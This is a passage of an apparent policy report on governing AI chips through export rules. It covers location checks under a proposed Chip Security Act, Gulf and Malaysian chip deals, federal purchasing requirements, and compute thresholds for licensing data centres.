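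Under the June amendment, Commerce could waive the requirements only if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and that existing export powers had not dealt with a sufficient volume of foreign chips outside the rule. It would also have to send Congress a quantitative analysis 30 days beforehand. The case for a waiver would be hard to make in 2027 because Huawei exports few AI chips. It might be easier by 2030, when any requirement for new circuitry would take effect.

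None of the May, July or June texts provides money for chipmakers, operators or BIS. The companies would pay for the mechanisms, and BIS would have to run the system from its existing budget unless Congress gave it more. Commerce would have to develop "incentives" for the whole industry, but it can't pay subsidies without money from Congress. The July draft suggested a cheaper incentive, faster licence processing for chips with stronger mechanisms, but the June amendment dropped it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* notes that the act could create new compliance costs for Nvidia. A company that breaks the rules would face the same penalties as for breaking existing export law.

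The Act exempts chips in the United States, so, as with licence conditions, servers that smugglers buy from an American reseller might have no active location check. Chipmakers would probably put the same firmware on every chip to avoid maintaining two versions, which would narrow this gap, but nobody in the United States would have to switch the check on.

### Do inspections remove the reason to build anything?

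Site audits satisfy the bill's definition of a security mechanism. If vendors could choose among the methods, many would probably prefer audits, because audits don't require changes to the product.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the vendor in the earlier example has chips at 500 sites abroad and that each site needs a $20,000 visit every quarter. Inspections would then cost $40m a year. The vendor earns $70bn of margin on exports, so it would prefer inspections if it expected a location feature to drive away as little as 0.06% of its export sales, and even more so if customers paid for the visits. In terms of the payoff table in "Why one chipmaker will not move alone", a mandate with a free choice of methods forces every vendor to do something, but not necessarily to build a feature.

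Under the June amendment, however, Commerce, not the vendor, decides which mechanisms to require, and it can vary them by region and by company. It could accept certifications from Microsoft for a data centre it runs in Japan and require pings from a new cloud company in Malaysia. A chipmaker that wanted to sell in Malaysia would then have to offer a ping check. So the incentive depends on a rule that Commerce has not written, and vendors will lobby over it as they have over the bill.

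Some operators, though nobody knows how many, would also prefer pings to on-site inspections. A cloud company that rents machines to banks, for example, might rather let a server time its chips' signed replies than admit foreign inspectors four times a year. Those operators would ask Nvidia and AMD for the feature, and a vendor that lacked it would risk losing their orders.

Inspections can also create demand for attestation, because replicas like those in the alleged Super Micro scheme can fool an inspector who only reads stickers. If Commerce required each inspected chip to sign a fresh random number, every vendor would need to build in a signing function, even for chips at sites that never connect to the internet. The bill does not require this, but it would be easy to add to the 2027 rule.

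Rehman's main objection to the inspections is that the bill calls them "periodic". An operator who knows when the auditors are coming can bring the missing chips back or borrow others. Nuclear inspectors make unannounced visits for this reason. Commerce could require random visits in its rule, because "periodic" does not exclude them.

Company certifications have a similar weakness. The June amendment calls them "attestations", but they are company statements, unrelated to a chip's signature. The July draft accepted them only from US-headquartered companies and their subsidiaries, which had to keep secure control of the chips. The June amendment also accepts them from any entity that Commerce considers reliable, but it states the control requirement only for the US companies and their subsidiaries. If that wording survived, a foreign cloud company with good connections in Washington might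 be able to certify its own chips on easier terms than a US company. Infobae, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that pings are the hardest of the bill's options to evade.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups opposed the bill in a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to Transformer. The semiconductor association opposed it again in March 2026.

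**The technology is untested.** The association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The 2025 letter argued that a demonstration under controlled conditions shows little about how a system would perform across tens of millions of chips and against people trying to defeat it.

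The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) Action Fund replies that working prototypes already run on H100s, and that chips already send out temperature and power data, so adding location data would need little technical change. It also argues that the demand for validation at global scale is circular, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. Foster makes the same case based on his private conversations with Nvidia.

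A prototype shows that a chip can answer a ping, but it is weak evidence that the chip would resist an opponent who has months to extract a key. Commerce could avoid the Catch-22 by starting with a few thousand chips in one country, measuring how many fail the check despite being where they should be, and then extending the rule. The June amendment would allow this, since the mechanisms can vary by region. Nvidia's decision to require its own monitoring software at some overseas neoclouds has made it harder for the industry to argue that location checks are infeasible.

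**Some data centres have no internet connection.** The trade groups pointed out that these sites can't answer pings. The July draft, dated six days before their letter, already accepted site audits, so their objection applies only to a rule that relies on pings alone.

**The groups warned that the mechanisms would bring steep costs and regulatory burdens.** The published engineering estimates for a firmware check are tiny compared with export revenue (see "What a chipmaker gains and loses by building a feature"). The groups' concern about administration is stronger. If Commerce required a report for every failed check, somebody would have to investigate tens of thousands of chips with slow connections, and the bill includes no estimate of that cost. The June amendment does require Commerce to analyse costs before it proposes a rule.

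**Foreign customers would lose trust in American chips.** Industry executives told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, that compulsory tracking would discourage export deals and cede markets to Chinese competitors. This could hurt Nvidia and AMD, as well as Microsoft and OpenAI, which are trying to build data centres abroad.

Transformer responds that delay-based checks need no backdoor or kill switch, which is correct but may not persuade a foreign government. The June amendment makes two further concessions, directing Commerce to be flexible where a country's laws restrict the export of data and to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity when it considers stronger mechanisms.

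The sponsors also respond that customers would gain. According to the bill's opening findings, security mechanisms could allow more flexible export controls, with faster and larger shipments to partner countries. But the operative clauses only call for Commerce to recommend such changes to Congress. A vendor can't count on extra sales from a recommendation, and a Malaysian customer would have to accept the check a year or more before finding out whether it brought easier licences. The sponsors could have answered this objection much better by writing a licence privilege into the bill.

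The trade groups wanted NIST to lead a feasibility review and develop tested standards before Congress required anything. The June amendment partly addresses this by requiring an assessment before the rule and consultation with industry, universities and security experts. The Commerce Secretary would have 210 days to complete the assessment and could delegate it to NIST.

A full standards process would take years, and the CAIS Action Fund treats the request as a way to delay the bill. Rehman likewise assumes that industry pressure explains the longer deadlines. They may be right, but the groups' argument has some merit for new hardware, where a mistake would last for a generation of chips. It is weak for a firmware check, because vendors can fix flaws with an update.

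The groups asked Congress to give export-control agencies more money before imposing technical requirements. BIS does need more staff, and would still need them with location checks, because someone has to follow up when a chip stops responding. But the two measures work better together. Inspectors who would otherwise have to guess where to go can use location checks to identify, for example, the ten sites out of 500 that most need a visit.

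The groups also noted that Chinese companies can rent chips remotely, which no location check would detect. A separate bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit authority over such rentals.

### Who would profit from the bill

Some companies that support the bill sell location-verification technology and would profit if Congress created a market for it. Their claims that the technology is ready deserve the same caution as the chipmakers' claims that it isn't. Prototypes that independent researchers can examine are better evidence than either side's claims.

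Nvidia could also benefit if Commerce accepted its existing service as a security mechanism. Nvidia would then have little left to build, while AMD and smaller designers would have to develop an equivalent or pay for one. Commerce could reduce this advantage by publishing what evidence it requires and accepting any supplier's method that provides it.

The advocacy groups have less obvious financial interests. They include the CAIS Action Fund, whose parent organisation works on risks from AI, and FDD Action, a national security group whose *Action Alert* (2026) urged committee members to support the bill before the March vote. Their support suggests that people with different reasons for worrying about AI chips can agree on location checks, though they might not agree on anything stronger.

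### Foster's proposal for chips that need a licence to run

The Chip Security Act would let officials locate a chip but not stop a smuggled one from working. The operating licences that Foster plans to propose in 2027 would give them that power, reviving the part of his 2025 plan that the Act left out.

He has not published a text, but a simple version could work like this:

1. The chip's firmware reads the chip's identity when it starts up.
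2. It looks for a licence that names that chip and carries the signature of the licensing authority.
3. It checks the signature and the licence's expiry date.
4. If the licence is missing or out of date, the chip refuses to run.

The expiry date matters because a check only at start-up would not affect a chip that smugglers never switched off. A diverted chip with a 90-day licence would stop working within three months unless someone renewed the licence. This would reduce what a buyer in China would pay for the chip, whereas a location check only raises the risk of getting caught.

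Nvidia could probably add a basic check with a firmware update, because its chips already refuse firmware that the company has not signed. A smuggler would try to keep the old firmware, steal the signing key or find a flaw in the check. The design with thousands of security blocks spread across the chip would be much harder to defeat, but it needs new silicon, so it could not appear for several years.

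A chipmaker would have much more to lose from this proposal than from the Chip Security Act. Customers would depend on a foreign authority to keep their data centres running, and a fault in the licensing system could stop thousands of honest customers' chips at once. If this reduced exports by 5% for the vendor in the earlier example, it would lose $3.5bn of margin a year. On average, two weeks of that loss would exceed the example's entire engineering cost for a location check.

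Foster says the Megaspeed scandal has increased support among his colleagues, and his party will control both chambers from January 2027. But supporters of the Chip Security Act have reassured foreign buyers by pointing out that it does not require a kill switch. If Congress started work on an operating licence a few months later, buyers would have good reason to believe the critics who called location checks a first step, and the earlier law could also be blamed for the trust that vendors lost.

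## Conditions in large chip deals with foreign governments

The Chip Security Act would set rules for every American exporter of AI chips. The White House can also negotiate terms for a single country's orders, and since May 2025 it has done so with several Gulf states. Any of these deals could make chip deliveries depend on a governance feature.

An ordinary licence application comes from an exporter that has already found a buyer. In a deal between governments, leaders or ministers first sign a framework that covers security in general terms. Officials then negotiate the details, which took about six months in the first Gulf deals, and BIS approves a set number of chips. The few buyers are usually companies that a government owns or controls, and their orders are very large. The US government has the most leverage before the first shipment, when the buyer has land, power and a launch date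 but no chips. If a vendor learned during the talks that the deal required a location check, it would probably have time to write the firmware.

A single large order can cover the cost of developing a governance feature. On 23 November 2026 the US government announced that it had approved the export of 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026). At the $25,000 price and 70% margin of the earlier example, the vendors would keep $5.25bn, or 52 times the example's $100m development cost. Developing the feature would be profitable if it raised the chance of approval by two percentage points. For a deal of 35,000 chips, the margin would be about $610m, and the feature would have to raise the chance by about 16 points.

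These figures assume that the vendor loses the whole margin if the deal fails, but while chips are scarce it could sell some of them to other buyers. If it could sell nine-tenths of the refused chips elsewhere, it would lose only $61m on the smaller deal, which is less than the feature costs, but still $525m on the Qatari deal.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025) describes a 1-gigawatt (GW) data centre in Abu Dhabi that would meet "robust US security standards" and form part of a planned 5GW cluster. According to the US Department of Commerce, the Emirati AI company G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. OpenAI and Oracle are developing the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, with G42. *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, a Reuters story carried by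 KSL, cites unnamed sources who said the UAE might import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year.

The first approval for G42 was much smaller. In November 2025, the Commerce Department let G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 Blackwell chips, according to its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. Judging by a later Saudi order, each Blackwell chip needs about 2.3 kilowatts of data-centre capacity, so 35,000 would use about 82 megawatts (MW), roughly a twelfth of the first gigawatt. American companies had separate approvals for their own projects in the UAE.

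In January 2026, G42 said it expected its first chips within months, which would let it start up the first 200MW of the campus, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов*.

BIS then removed the limit for the buyers it trusted. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a rule effective from 10 July 2026, lets three groups receive advanced chips without a licence: Emirati government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and listed American AI companies with their subsidiaries. Every end user in the transaction must be on the approved list.

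The two Emirati companies must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply to BIS to keep their status. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. G42 plans to do it by giving American investors majority ownership, according to people familiar with the discussions cited in a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times republished as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*.

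### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi buyer is Humain, a state-backed company founded in May 2025. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns 51% of it, and the oil company Aramco has held the rest since 1 November 2026 (Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* describes the sale). Nvidia announced at Humain's launch that it would supply several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 Blackwells.

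The Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300 equivalents for Humain on the same day it approved G42's. Amwal's *هُومَان تتسلم أول شحنة من أحدث رقاقات الذكاء الاصطناعي من NVIDIA* reports that Humain's chief executive announced soon afterwards that the first shipment had arrived, but did not give its size. It also reports plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia units over three years, and for Amazon's cloud division to deploy and manage up to 150,000 GPUs in Riyadh.

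The next orders are smaller than those plans suggest. *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (The National, 2026) reports that Humain and Nvidia agreed in October 2026 on 84MW of capacity, or about 27,000 GPUs. About 6,000 are Blackwell chips due to start running by the end of 2026. The other 21,000 are Vera Rubin chips planned from mid-2027, mostly for an unnamed American customer, and they still depend on final agreements. With the original 18,000, this makes 45,000 chips, more than Commerce approved for Humain in 2025. Saudi Arabia does not have the UAE's licence-free status, so BIS should get another chance to set conditions before the Rubin chips ship.

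### What the buyers have agreed to

The American and Emirati governments have published some of the terms, and others are known only from press reports or a company's promise. The reports come from Reuters and CNBC, and Profit by Pakistan Today's *US clears $1 billion Nvidia chip sales to Gulf state–backed AI firms* (2025) relays the CNBC reporting.

| Term | How it became public |
|---|---|
| The Abu Dhabi campus reserves its computing power for large US cloud companies and approved providers, with stricter customer checks | Commerce Department statement |
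| The UAE invests in, builds or finances US data centres at least as large as its own | White House statement |
| G42 and Humain meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" | Commerce published this phrase but not the requirements |
| The UAE replaces Chinese-developed systems, removes Chinese staff and sells related holdings | Press report |
| The UAE may import 500,000 chips a year | Press report from unnamed sources |
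| Humain buys no Huawei equipment | Humain's own promise |
| Two Emirati AI companies become American by 6 April 2027 | BIS rule |

If any of these deals already requires a location check, the requirement is most likely in the third row of the table. A buyer could meet the terms in every other row without any change to a chip. People familiar with the approvals declined to give Bloomberg the specific security conditions, according to NDTV Profit's *US Approves Sale Of 35,000 AI Chips To UAE’s G42, Saudis’ Humain*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said only that his company had to meet "very strict conditions" for its own exports to the UAE.

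The reported Emirati concessions are good evidence that a buyer will make large concessions to secure supply. Replacing equipment, dismissing staff and selling investments are all much more burdensome than letting a server time a chip's replies. Other customers seem to value secure supply too. After the Saudi approval, the chief executive of the video start-up Luma AI said that the biggest uncertainty about using Saudi data centres had gone (Semafor, *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive*). Humain is an investor in Luma, so he had a reason to be positive.

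But the size of these projects also makes inspections cheap, which weakens the case for a governance feature. If a site holds 30,000 chips and quarterly inspections cost $20,000 each, as in the earlier example, inspections cost less than $3 per chip each year. The inspector can also check just a sample. If 1% of the chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of revealing at least one missing chip. The inspector would still need attestation to spot replicas, so attestation may be the most natural technical condition for a Gulf deal. But Nvidia's current chips already support it, so Nvidia would have little new to build.

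### Exporting whole AI systems

The United States also has a general programme for sales of this kind, the American AI Exports Program, which Executive Order 14320 created in July 2025. According to Morgan Lewis, the programme supports "full-stack" packages and requires them to comply with export controls. A package combines chips and data-centre equipment with models, applications and security measures. Groups of companies propose packages for particular countries, state who would build, own and operate the data centres, and can ask for federal support such as loans.

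The Commerce Department could favour packages whose chips have a location check. The companies in a group would then press their chip supplier for the feature, and could keep it switched on if they ran the data centre. But the incentive would be only as large as the federal support, because a vendor could still sell outside the programme. The order's security requirement covers AI models and systems, so Commerce itself would have to add the location check as a criterion.

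### Malaysia and Singapore

Malaysia's chip supply depends more on ordinary licensing than the Gulf's does. The November 2026 rule brought Malaysia and Singapore under licensing. Commerce has also warned that if a government tolerates evasion, it might respond with import restrictions and Entity List designations, according to The Vanguard USA. So the rule puts pressure on governments as well as companies.

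The Malaysian government has chosen to cooperate. Its second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said on 25 November that officials were negotiating with Washington and that "we will comply" (The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*). The country has made several commitments of its own:

- Since July 2025, anyone sending advanced American AI chips out of Malaysia has needed a permit. An investment bank quoted in Bernama's *MITI’s AI chip export rule has no impact on Malaysia data centres* hoped that this would placate Washington.
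- The government has pledged to tell data-centre operators not to host or serve companies that the United States has blacklisted.
- Operators will have to declare the GPUs that fall under US export controls, but not other GPUs, as The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* reports. The ministry drafting a data-centre bill expects to present it to parliament in 2027.

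Location checks would complement the last measure. Operators would declare how many chips they have, and pings could test whether those chips are still in the region. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, also wants the United States to tell his government which companies plan to import GPUs, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions*. An agreement to share the results both ways might therefore be easier to reach than one that requires only one side to share.

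Singapore's authorities similarly complained on 12 November that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in a 2025 investigation that included Megaspeed, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. If the US government kept location data to itself, a deal would do little to help local investigators catch smugglers.

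A settlement would be valuable to Malaysia. The Malaysian bank CIMB estimates the new curbs could cut economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points in its worst case, which assumes six months of disruption and delays to a quarter of data-centre construction. But location checks would not affect remote rentals, and industry estimates suggest Chinese customers use about half of Malaysia's 1.4GW of data-centre capacity.

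### How far the lever reaches

Conditions in a deal apply only to the chips sold under it. The 70,000 chips that Commerce approved for G42 and Humain in 2025 equal about 1% of the Institute for Progress's estimate of American production in 2026. This narrow coverage limits the enforcement of governance features more than their development, because a vendor that writes firmware for one big customer can offer it to all its customers. Designing new silicon for one deal would be a much bigger risk. G42 went from a 35,000-chip limit to licence-free purchases in under eight months, and a condition attached to the first approval could have lapsed just as quickly.

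Removing the licence also removes the easiest place to attach a condition. BIS still decides who stays on the Emirati list, so it could ask for location evidence if the two local companies miss the April deadline and have to reapply. Morgan Lewis expects the July rule to be the template for other Gulf or partner countries. If BIS copies it without a location check, those countries will have a good argument for the same treatment.

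If a condition is secret, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether it is strict or whether the buyer has met it. Rival vendors also can't tell what they would have to build to win the next order, so a secret requirement gives the wider industry less reason to prepare than a public one would.

Buyers can also offer things unrelated to chip security. The UAE has pledged to invest $1.4tn in the United States, and Saudi Arabia raised its pledge from $600bn to $1tn during the visit on which Humain got its approval. A group including Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and chair of G42, also agreed to pay $500m for 49% of a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. Democrats have called this a major conflict of interest, and the White House denies any conflict. If a buyer can get chips by investing or by helping in a war, a location check adds less to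 its chance of approval, so vendors have less reason to offer one.

Gulf customers are less able to switch to Chinese chips than they may seem. Huawei tried to sell its accelerators to the UAE, ServerNews reports, but G42 had promised to divest from Huawei, and Humain has said it won't buy Huawei equipment. These promises make it harder for a customer to switch to Huawei over a location check, so they reduce D, the margin a vendor loses to distrust. Huawei also has few chips to export. Customers could still switch between American suppliers (Humain has partnerships with AMD, Qualcomm and Groq as well as Nvidia), so the US government would need to set the same condition for all of them.

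### Would verified location bring more approvals?

Supporters of location checks expect Washington to approve larger sales if it can see where the chips are. The Gulf deals partly support this expectation. The US government blocked major GPU exports to the Gulf because it feared the chips would reach China, and it allowed them only after the buyers made security commitments. The National's *Trump AI diplomacy* (2025) credits security guarantees with making the Abu Dhabi campus possible.

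The later approvals suggest the opposite. When BIS lifted the UAE's licence requirement, it cited the country's military partnership, its investment, its own export controls and the American export control officer stationed there. An American official told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had proved a reliable ally by fighting alongside the United States against Iran. In Qatar, up to 200,000 of the 300,000 chips will go into American-owned data centres, and the rest will go to the state-owned company QAI. American ownership seems to reassure officials much as a location check would. If the undisclosed conditions include location checks, the Gulf deals are better evidence for the supporters than they appear.

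The claim is more convincing for countries that can't offer a military alliance or a trillion dollars. BIS's November rule put Malaysia and four other countries under licensing because the agency saw "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" there, and a location check is directly relevant to that risk. Malaysia's negotiations would be a good place to try making the check a condition. If BIS promised larger quotas to Malaysian operators that ran it, vendors could see within a year how many more chips the check let them sell.

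## Requirements set by buyers and for large data centres

Export rules and foreign deals do not cover chips in American data centres, but a government can still influence those chips through demand. It can refuse to buy accelerators, or cloud services that run on them, unless the chips meet a security specification. It can also require operators of data centres above a certain size to install only hardware that can prove its identity, location or use.

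### How a purchasing rule reaches the chipmaker

Federal agencies rent much of their computing power, so a clause about chips would usually affect a cloud company first. Suppose the Pentagon wanted every accelerator that runs its AI models to sign a fresh statement of its identity and firmware:

1. The Pentagon adds the requirement to its acquisition rules, and contracting officers put it in new cloud contracts.
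2. A cloud company such as Microsoft or Amazon works out which of its chips can comply, and makes compliance a condition of its next order from server makers.
3. The server makers ask Nvidia or AMD for the firmware.
4. An auditor asks a sample of chips for signatures, and the cloud company risks losing the contract if they can't produce them.

A cloud company could meet a government purchasing clause by upgrading all its chips, or by putting compliant ones only in the separate data centres it runs for government customers. The second option would be cheaper, so the clause might change nothing for its other customers.

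In Section 889 of the 2019 defence act, Congress barred agencies from buying certain Huawei and ZTE equipment and from contracting with most companies that use it, even if they use it only for work unrelated to the government. A similar clause on accelerators would make a cloud company choose between its federal contracts and its non-compliant chips. A company with a million older chips might well give up the contracts.

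### What defence and cloud rules already ask for

The US defence act for fiscal 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, comes close to such a requirement. AGORA, a public database of AI laws, gives the full text of the relevant section in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025). The Pentagon must write a security framework for the AI it acquires, covering counterfeit parts, tampering and continuous monitoring, among other things. It must then make the framework binding on companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI for it. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) explains that it will do this through the defence acquisition rules and its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors.

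Nvidia would not fall under the section merely because it sold the chips. The definition of covered technology lists source code, model weights and training data, but not chips. It also includes "all associated components", which a willing official could read as including accelerators. The Pentagon could probably require attestation as a defence against counterfeits without new legislation. But the act also requires it to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development, which gives contractors an argument against any demanding hardware rule.

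A companion section ordered a department-wide AI security policy within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. Counterfeit parts are also among the risks the policy must address, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

Civilian agencies rely on FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services, which draws on NIST's catalogue of security controls. Those controls include keeping an inventory of components and guarding against counterfeits. Defence contracts generally also require cloud companies to keep the department's data in the United States or its territories. So the government already cares where some of its computing happens, but it relies on the provider's records and audits rather than evidence from the chips.

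This year's defence bills point in a similar direction. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) notes that lawmakers were adding sourcing bans and frameworks for supply-chain risk. The Senate committee's version would also make the Pentagon buy AI hardware and cloud services competitively and favour technology from several vendors, according to Traders Union's *Senate NDAA markup adds Warren-backed housing and contractor transparency measures*. The Pentagon would therefore need a specification that AMD and others could meet as well as Nvidia, perhaps built on the attestation standards these companies already share. Congressional leaders had not published the final text by 4 December.

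Earlier defence security rules give some idea of how companies would respond. The law firm Freshfields says some contractors accepted the terms without taking the time to understand them, while those that invested early gained "a valuable competitive edge".

### Is the government a large enough customer?

The Pentagon's plans would make it a much bigger buyer of accelerators. *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization* (Edwards, 2026) reports a request of $29.5bn for fiscal 2027 and quotes an official who wants government-owned infrastructure to "maximize federal buying power". RIA Novosti, the Russian state news agency, found in the budget documents that this money was for supercomputers and chips, within a $46bn total that also covers data centres and related equipment.

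The Institute for Progress estimates American production in 2026 at 6.9 million B300-equivalents, worth about $172bn at the earlier example's average price of $25,000. If the Pentagon spent half of the $29.5bn on accelerators and the rest on servers, networks and storage, its accelerator purchases would come to nearly $15bn, or 9% of the value of that production. The true share would be lower, because a B300 probably costs more than $25,000 and production is growing.

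But Congress may not provide the money. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*, the $46bn is part of a $350bn package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Democrats take over both chambers in January, and The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the future of defence spending for the year uncertain. Without the package, the government's share might be nearer 1%, based on a guess that agencies account for $2bn of accelerators a year, mostly through the cloud.

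At a 70% margin, even $2bn of sales would earn a vendor $1.4bn, or 14 times the example's $100m engineering cost. But if the vendor could sell nine-tenths of those chips elsewhere during a shortage, it would lose only $140m by refusing, and a firmware feature would barely pay for itself. On the same assumptions, it would lose about $1bn by refusing the Pentagon's money. A large public order is therefore enough to pay for a firmware feature, and a commitment to buy in advance could make the order more dependable.

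A customer with 9% of the market is unlikely to persuade Nvidia to switch a feature on for the other 91%, so Nvidia would sell it as an option. This would avoid most of the distrust that makes governance features expensive, because foreign buyers could leave off the function the American military asked for, though some might still suspect it. Government purchasing is therefore better suited to getting a feature designed and tested than to getting it widely used.

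### Which features agencies would want

Agencies would have their own reasons to pay for attestation, since a counterfeit or doctored chip in a military system is a serious security problem. They would have little interest in a ping check of a chip's location, because the Pentagon knows where its data centres are and doesn't want classified machines responding to an outside server. They would certainly refuse a kill switch that someone else controlled.

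Military buyers might want chips that need a licence to operate, as protection against theft, if they held the keys themselves. An outside licensing authority could later use the same circuitry. A military order for tamper-resistant licensing hardware could therefore pay for a design that no commercial customer would ask for.

The government can also set terms as a landlord. The Army is offering long leases on land at nine bases to companies that will build data centres with their own power supply (Wilkins, 2026, *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers on Military Bases*). A lease could require approved chips even if the Army never used the computing power. *House NDAA provision could derail Army data center projects* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that John Garamendi, a Democratic congressman from California, has asked about the supply-chain security of such projects.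 Developers would accept a chip requirement only if they still preferred a military site to private land, which they may while sites and power are hard to find.

### Approved hardware for large data centres

Regulation of operators could reach private data centres that sell nothing to the government. It could work in four steps:

1. **Threshold.** The law covers any site with more than a set amount of computing power.
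2. **Registration.** The operator reports the site's address and owner, and the type and serial number of each chip.
3. **Approved hardware.** A regulator publishes the functions that chips must have and tests the products that vendors submit. After a set date, operators may install only chips that pass.
4. **Audit.** Inspectors compare the chips' signed replies with the register and visit some sites.

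Governments have already tried the registration step. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI called for companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The European Union requires data centres of 500 kilowatts and above to report their energy use, but neither measure set requirements for the chips themselves.

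The approved list would shift the disadvantage from the first vendor to add the feature to any vendor without it, which couldn't sell to large sites. If two vendors each sell $30bn of chips a year to covered sites and only one qualifies, the other has $21bn of margin at risk, and the qualifying vendor can take as many of those orders as its chip supply allows. Each therefore has a strong reason to qualify first.

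A rule that large data centres use only approved chips works only if the regulator would really block chips that fail. If AMD qualified and Nvidia did not, AMD could replace only a small part of Nvidia's output. The regulator would have to either waive the rule or stop most new data centres. It would almost certainly waive the rule, and Nvidia would know this. A more credible rule would let operators keep buying unapproved chips but subject them to burdens such as resident inspectors or monthly audits. Customers would then pay more for an approved chip, and Nvidia could not defeat the rule by waiting.

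### Thresholds in published proposals

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing international AI agreements, four of which set numerical thresholds. One limits only the total computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The other three also limit the speed of a cluster, measured in FLOP per second or in chips. A rule for data-centre operators needs a limit on speed, because a regulator can check it by counting chips before any training starts.

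The strictest of the three proposals is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that would halt development of AI far more capable than people. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) allow much larger training runs.

An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so the limits can be expressed as numbers of chips. Dividing the largest permitted training run by a cluster's speed gives the time the cluster would need to reach that limit.

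| Proposal | Largest training run allowed | Cluster that needs a licence or monitoring | Time for a cluster of that size to reach the training limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | More than 16 H100s | 2 years |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | About 100 H100s | 300 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | About 1,000 H100s | 30 years |

Scher and colleagues would ban fairly small training runs, so they need a low threshold for monitoring clusters. An unmonitored cluster of 1,000 H100s could break the training limit in 12 days. The threshold of 16 H100s would affect few individuals, because that many chips cost around $500,000 in 2025.

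BIS's November rule on rentals to Chinese companies sets a licensing threshold of about 750 H100s. That threshold falls between the two looser proposals, but it has a different purpose and places no limit on training.

Any of these thresholds would need to fall over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI ability drops by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a threshold of 10,000 chips today would have to fall to about 370 in three years to cover models of the same ability.

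### How many sites and chips a threshold would catch

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch has traced 15.7 million of these to an owner and about three million, or 15% of the total, to particular large sites. Nobody has published the full distribution of chips by site, so the table below uses an assumed one, with 30% of the chips in sites averaging 200,000 chips, 40% in sites averaging 25,000, 20% in sites averaging 2,500 and 8% in sites averaging 250. It counts every chip as one H100 and prices inspections at $20,000 a quarter, as before.

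| Threshold (chips) | Sites covered | Share of chips covered | Chips left out | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 | 30% | 14.1m | $2.4m |
| 10,000 | 350 | 70% | 6.1m | $28m |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 90% | 2.0m | $160m |
| 100 | 8,400 | 98% | 0.4m | $670m |

Different assumptions would change the numbers a lot, but probably not the pattern. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 chips to 1,000 covers another fifth of the chips and multiplies the number of sites by nearly six. Even at the 10,000 threshold, a chipmaker whose chips did not meet the requirement would lose access to most of the market.

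A threshold of 10,000 chips is also about as low as outsiders can check. A site of that size draws around 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A satellite-image classifier that Koopmanschap and Barten cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. A site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. Even large sites could go undetected if a state worked to hide them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s cannot be ruled out.

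A national regulator can cover smaller clusters than a treaty partner can, because it can require vendors to report their sales and then look for buyers who haven't registered. Scher and colleagues propose that governments do this, and interview technicians who build data centres, to find clusters as small as 16 chips. They expect clusters of fewer than about 100 chips to be difficult to find.

### Chips already installed

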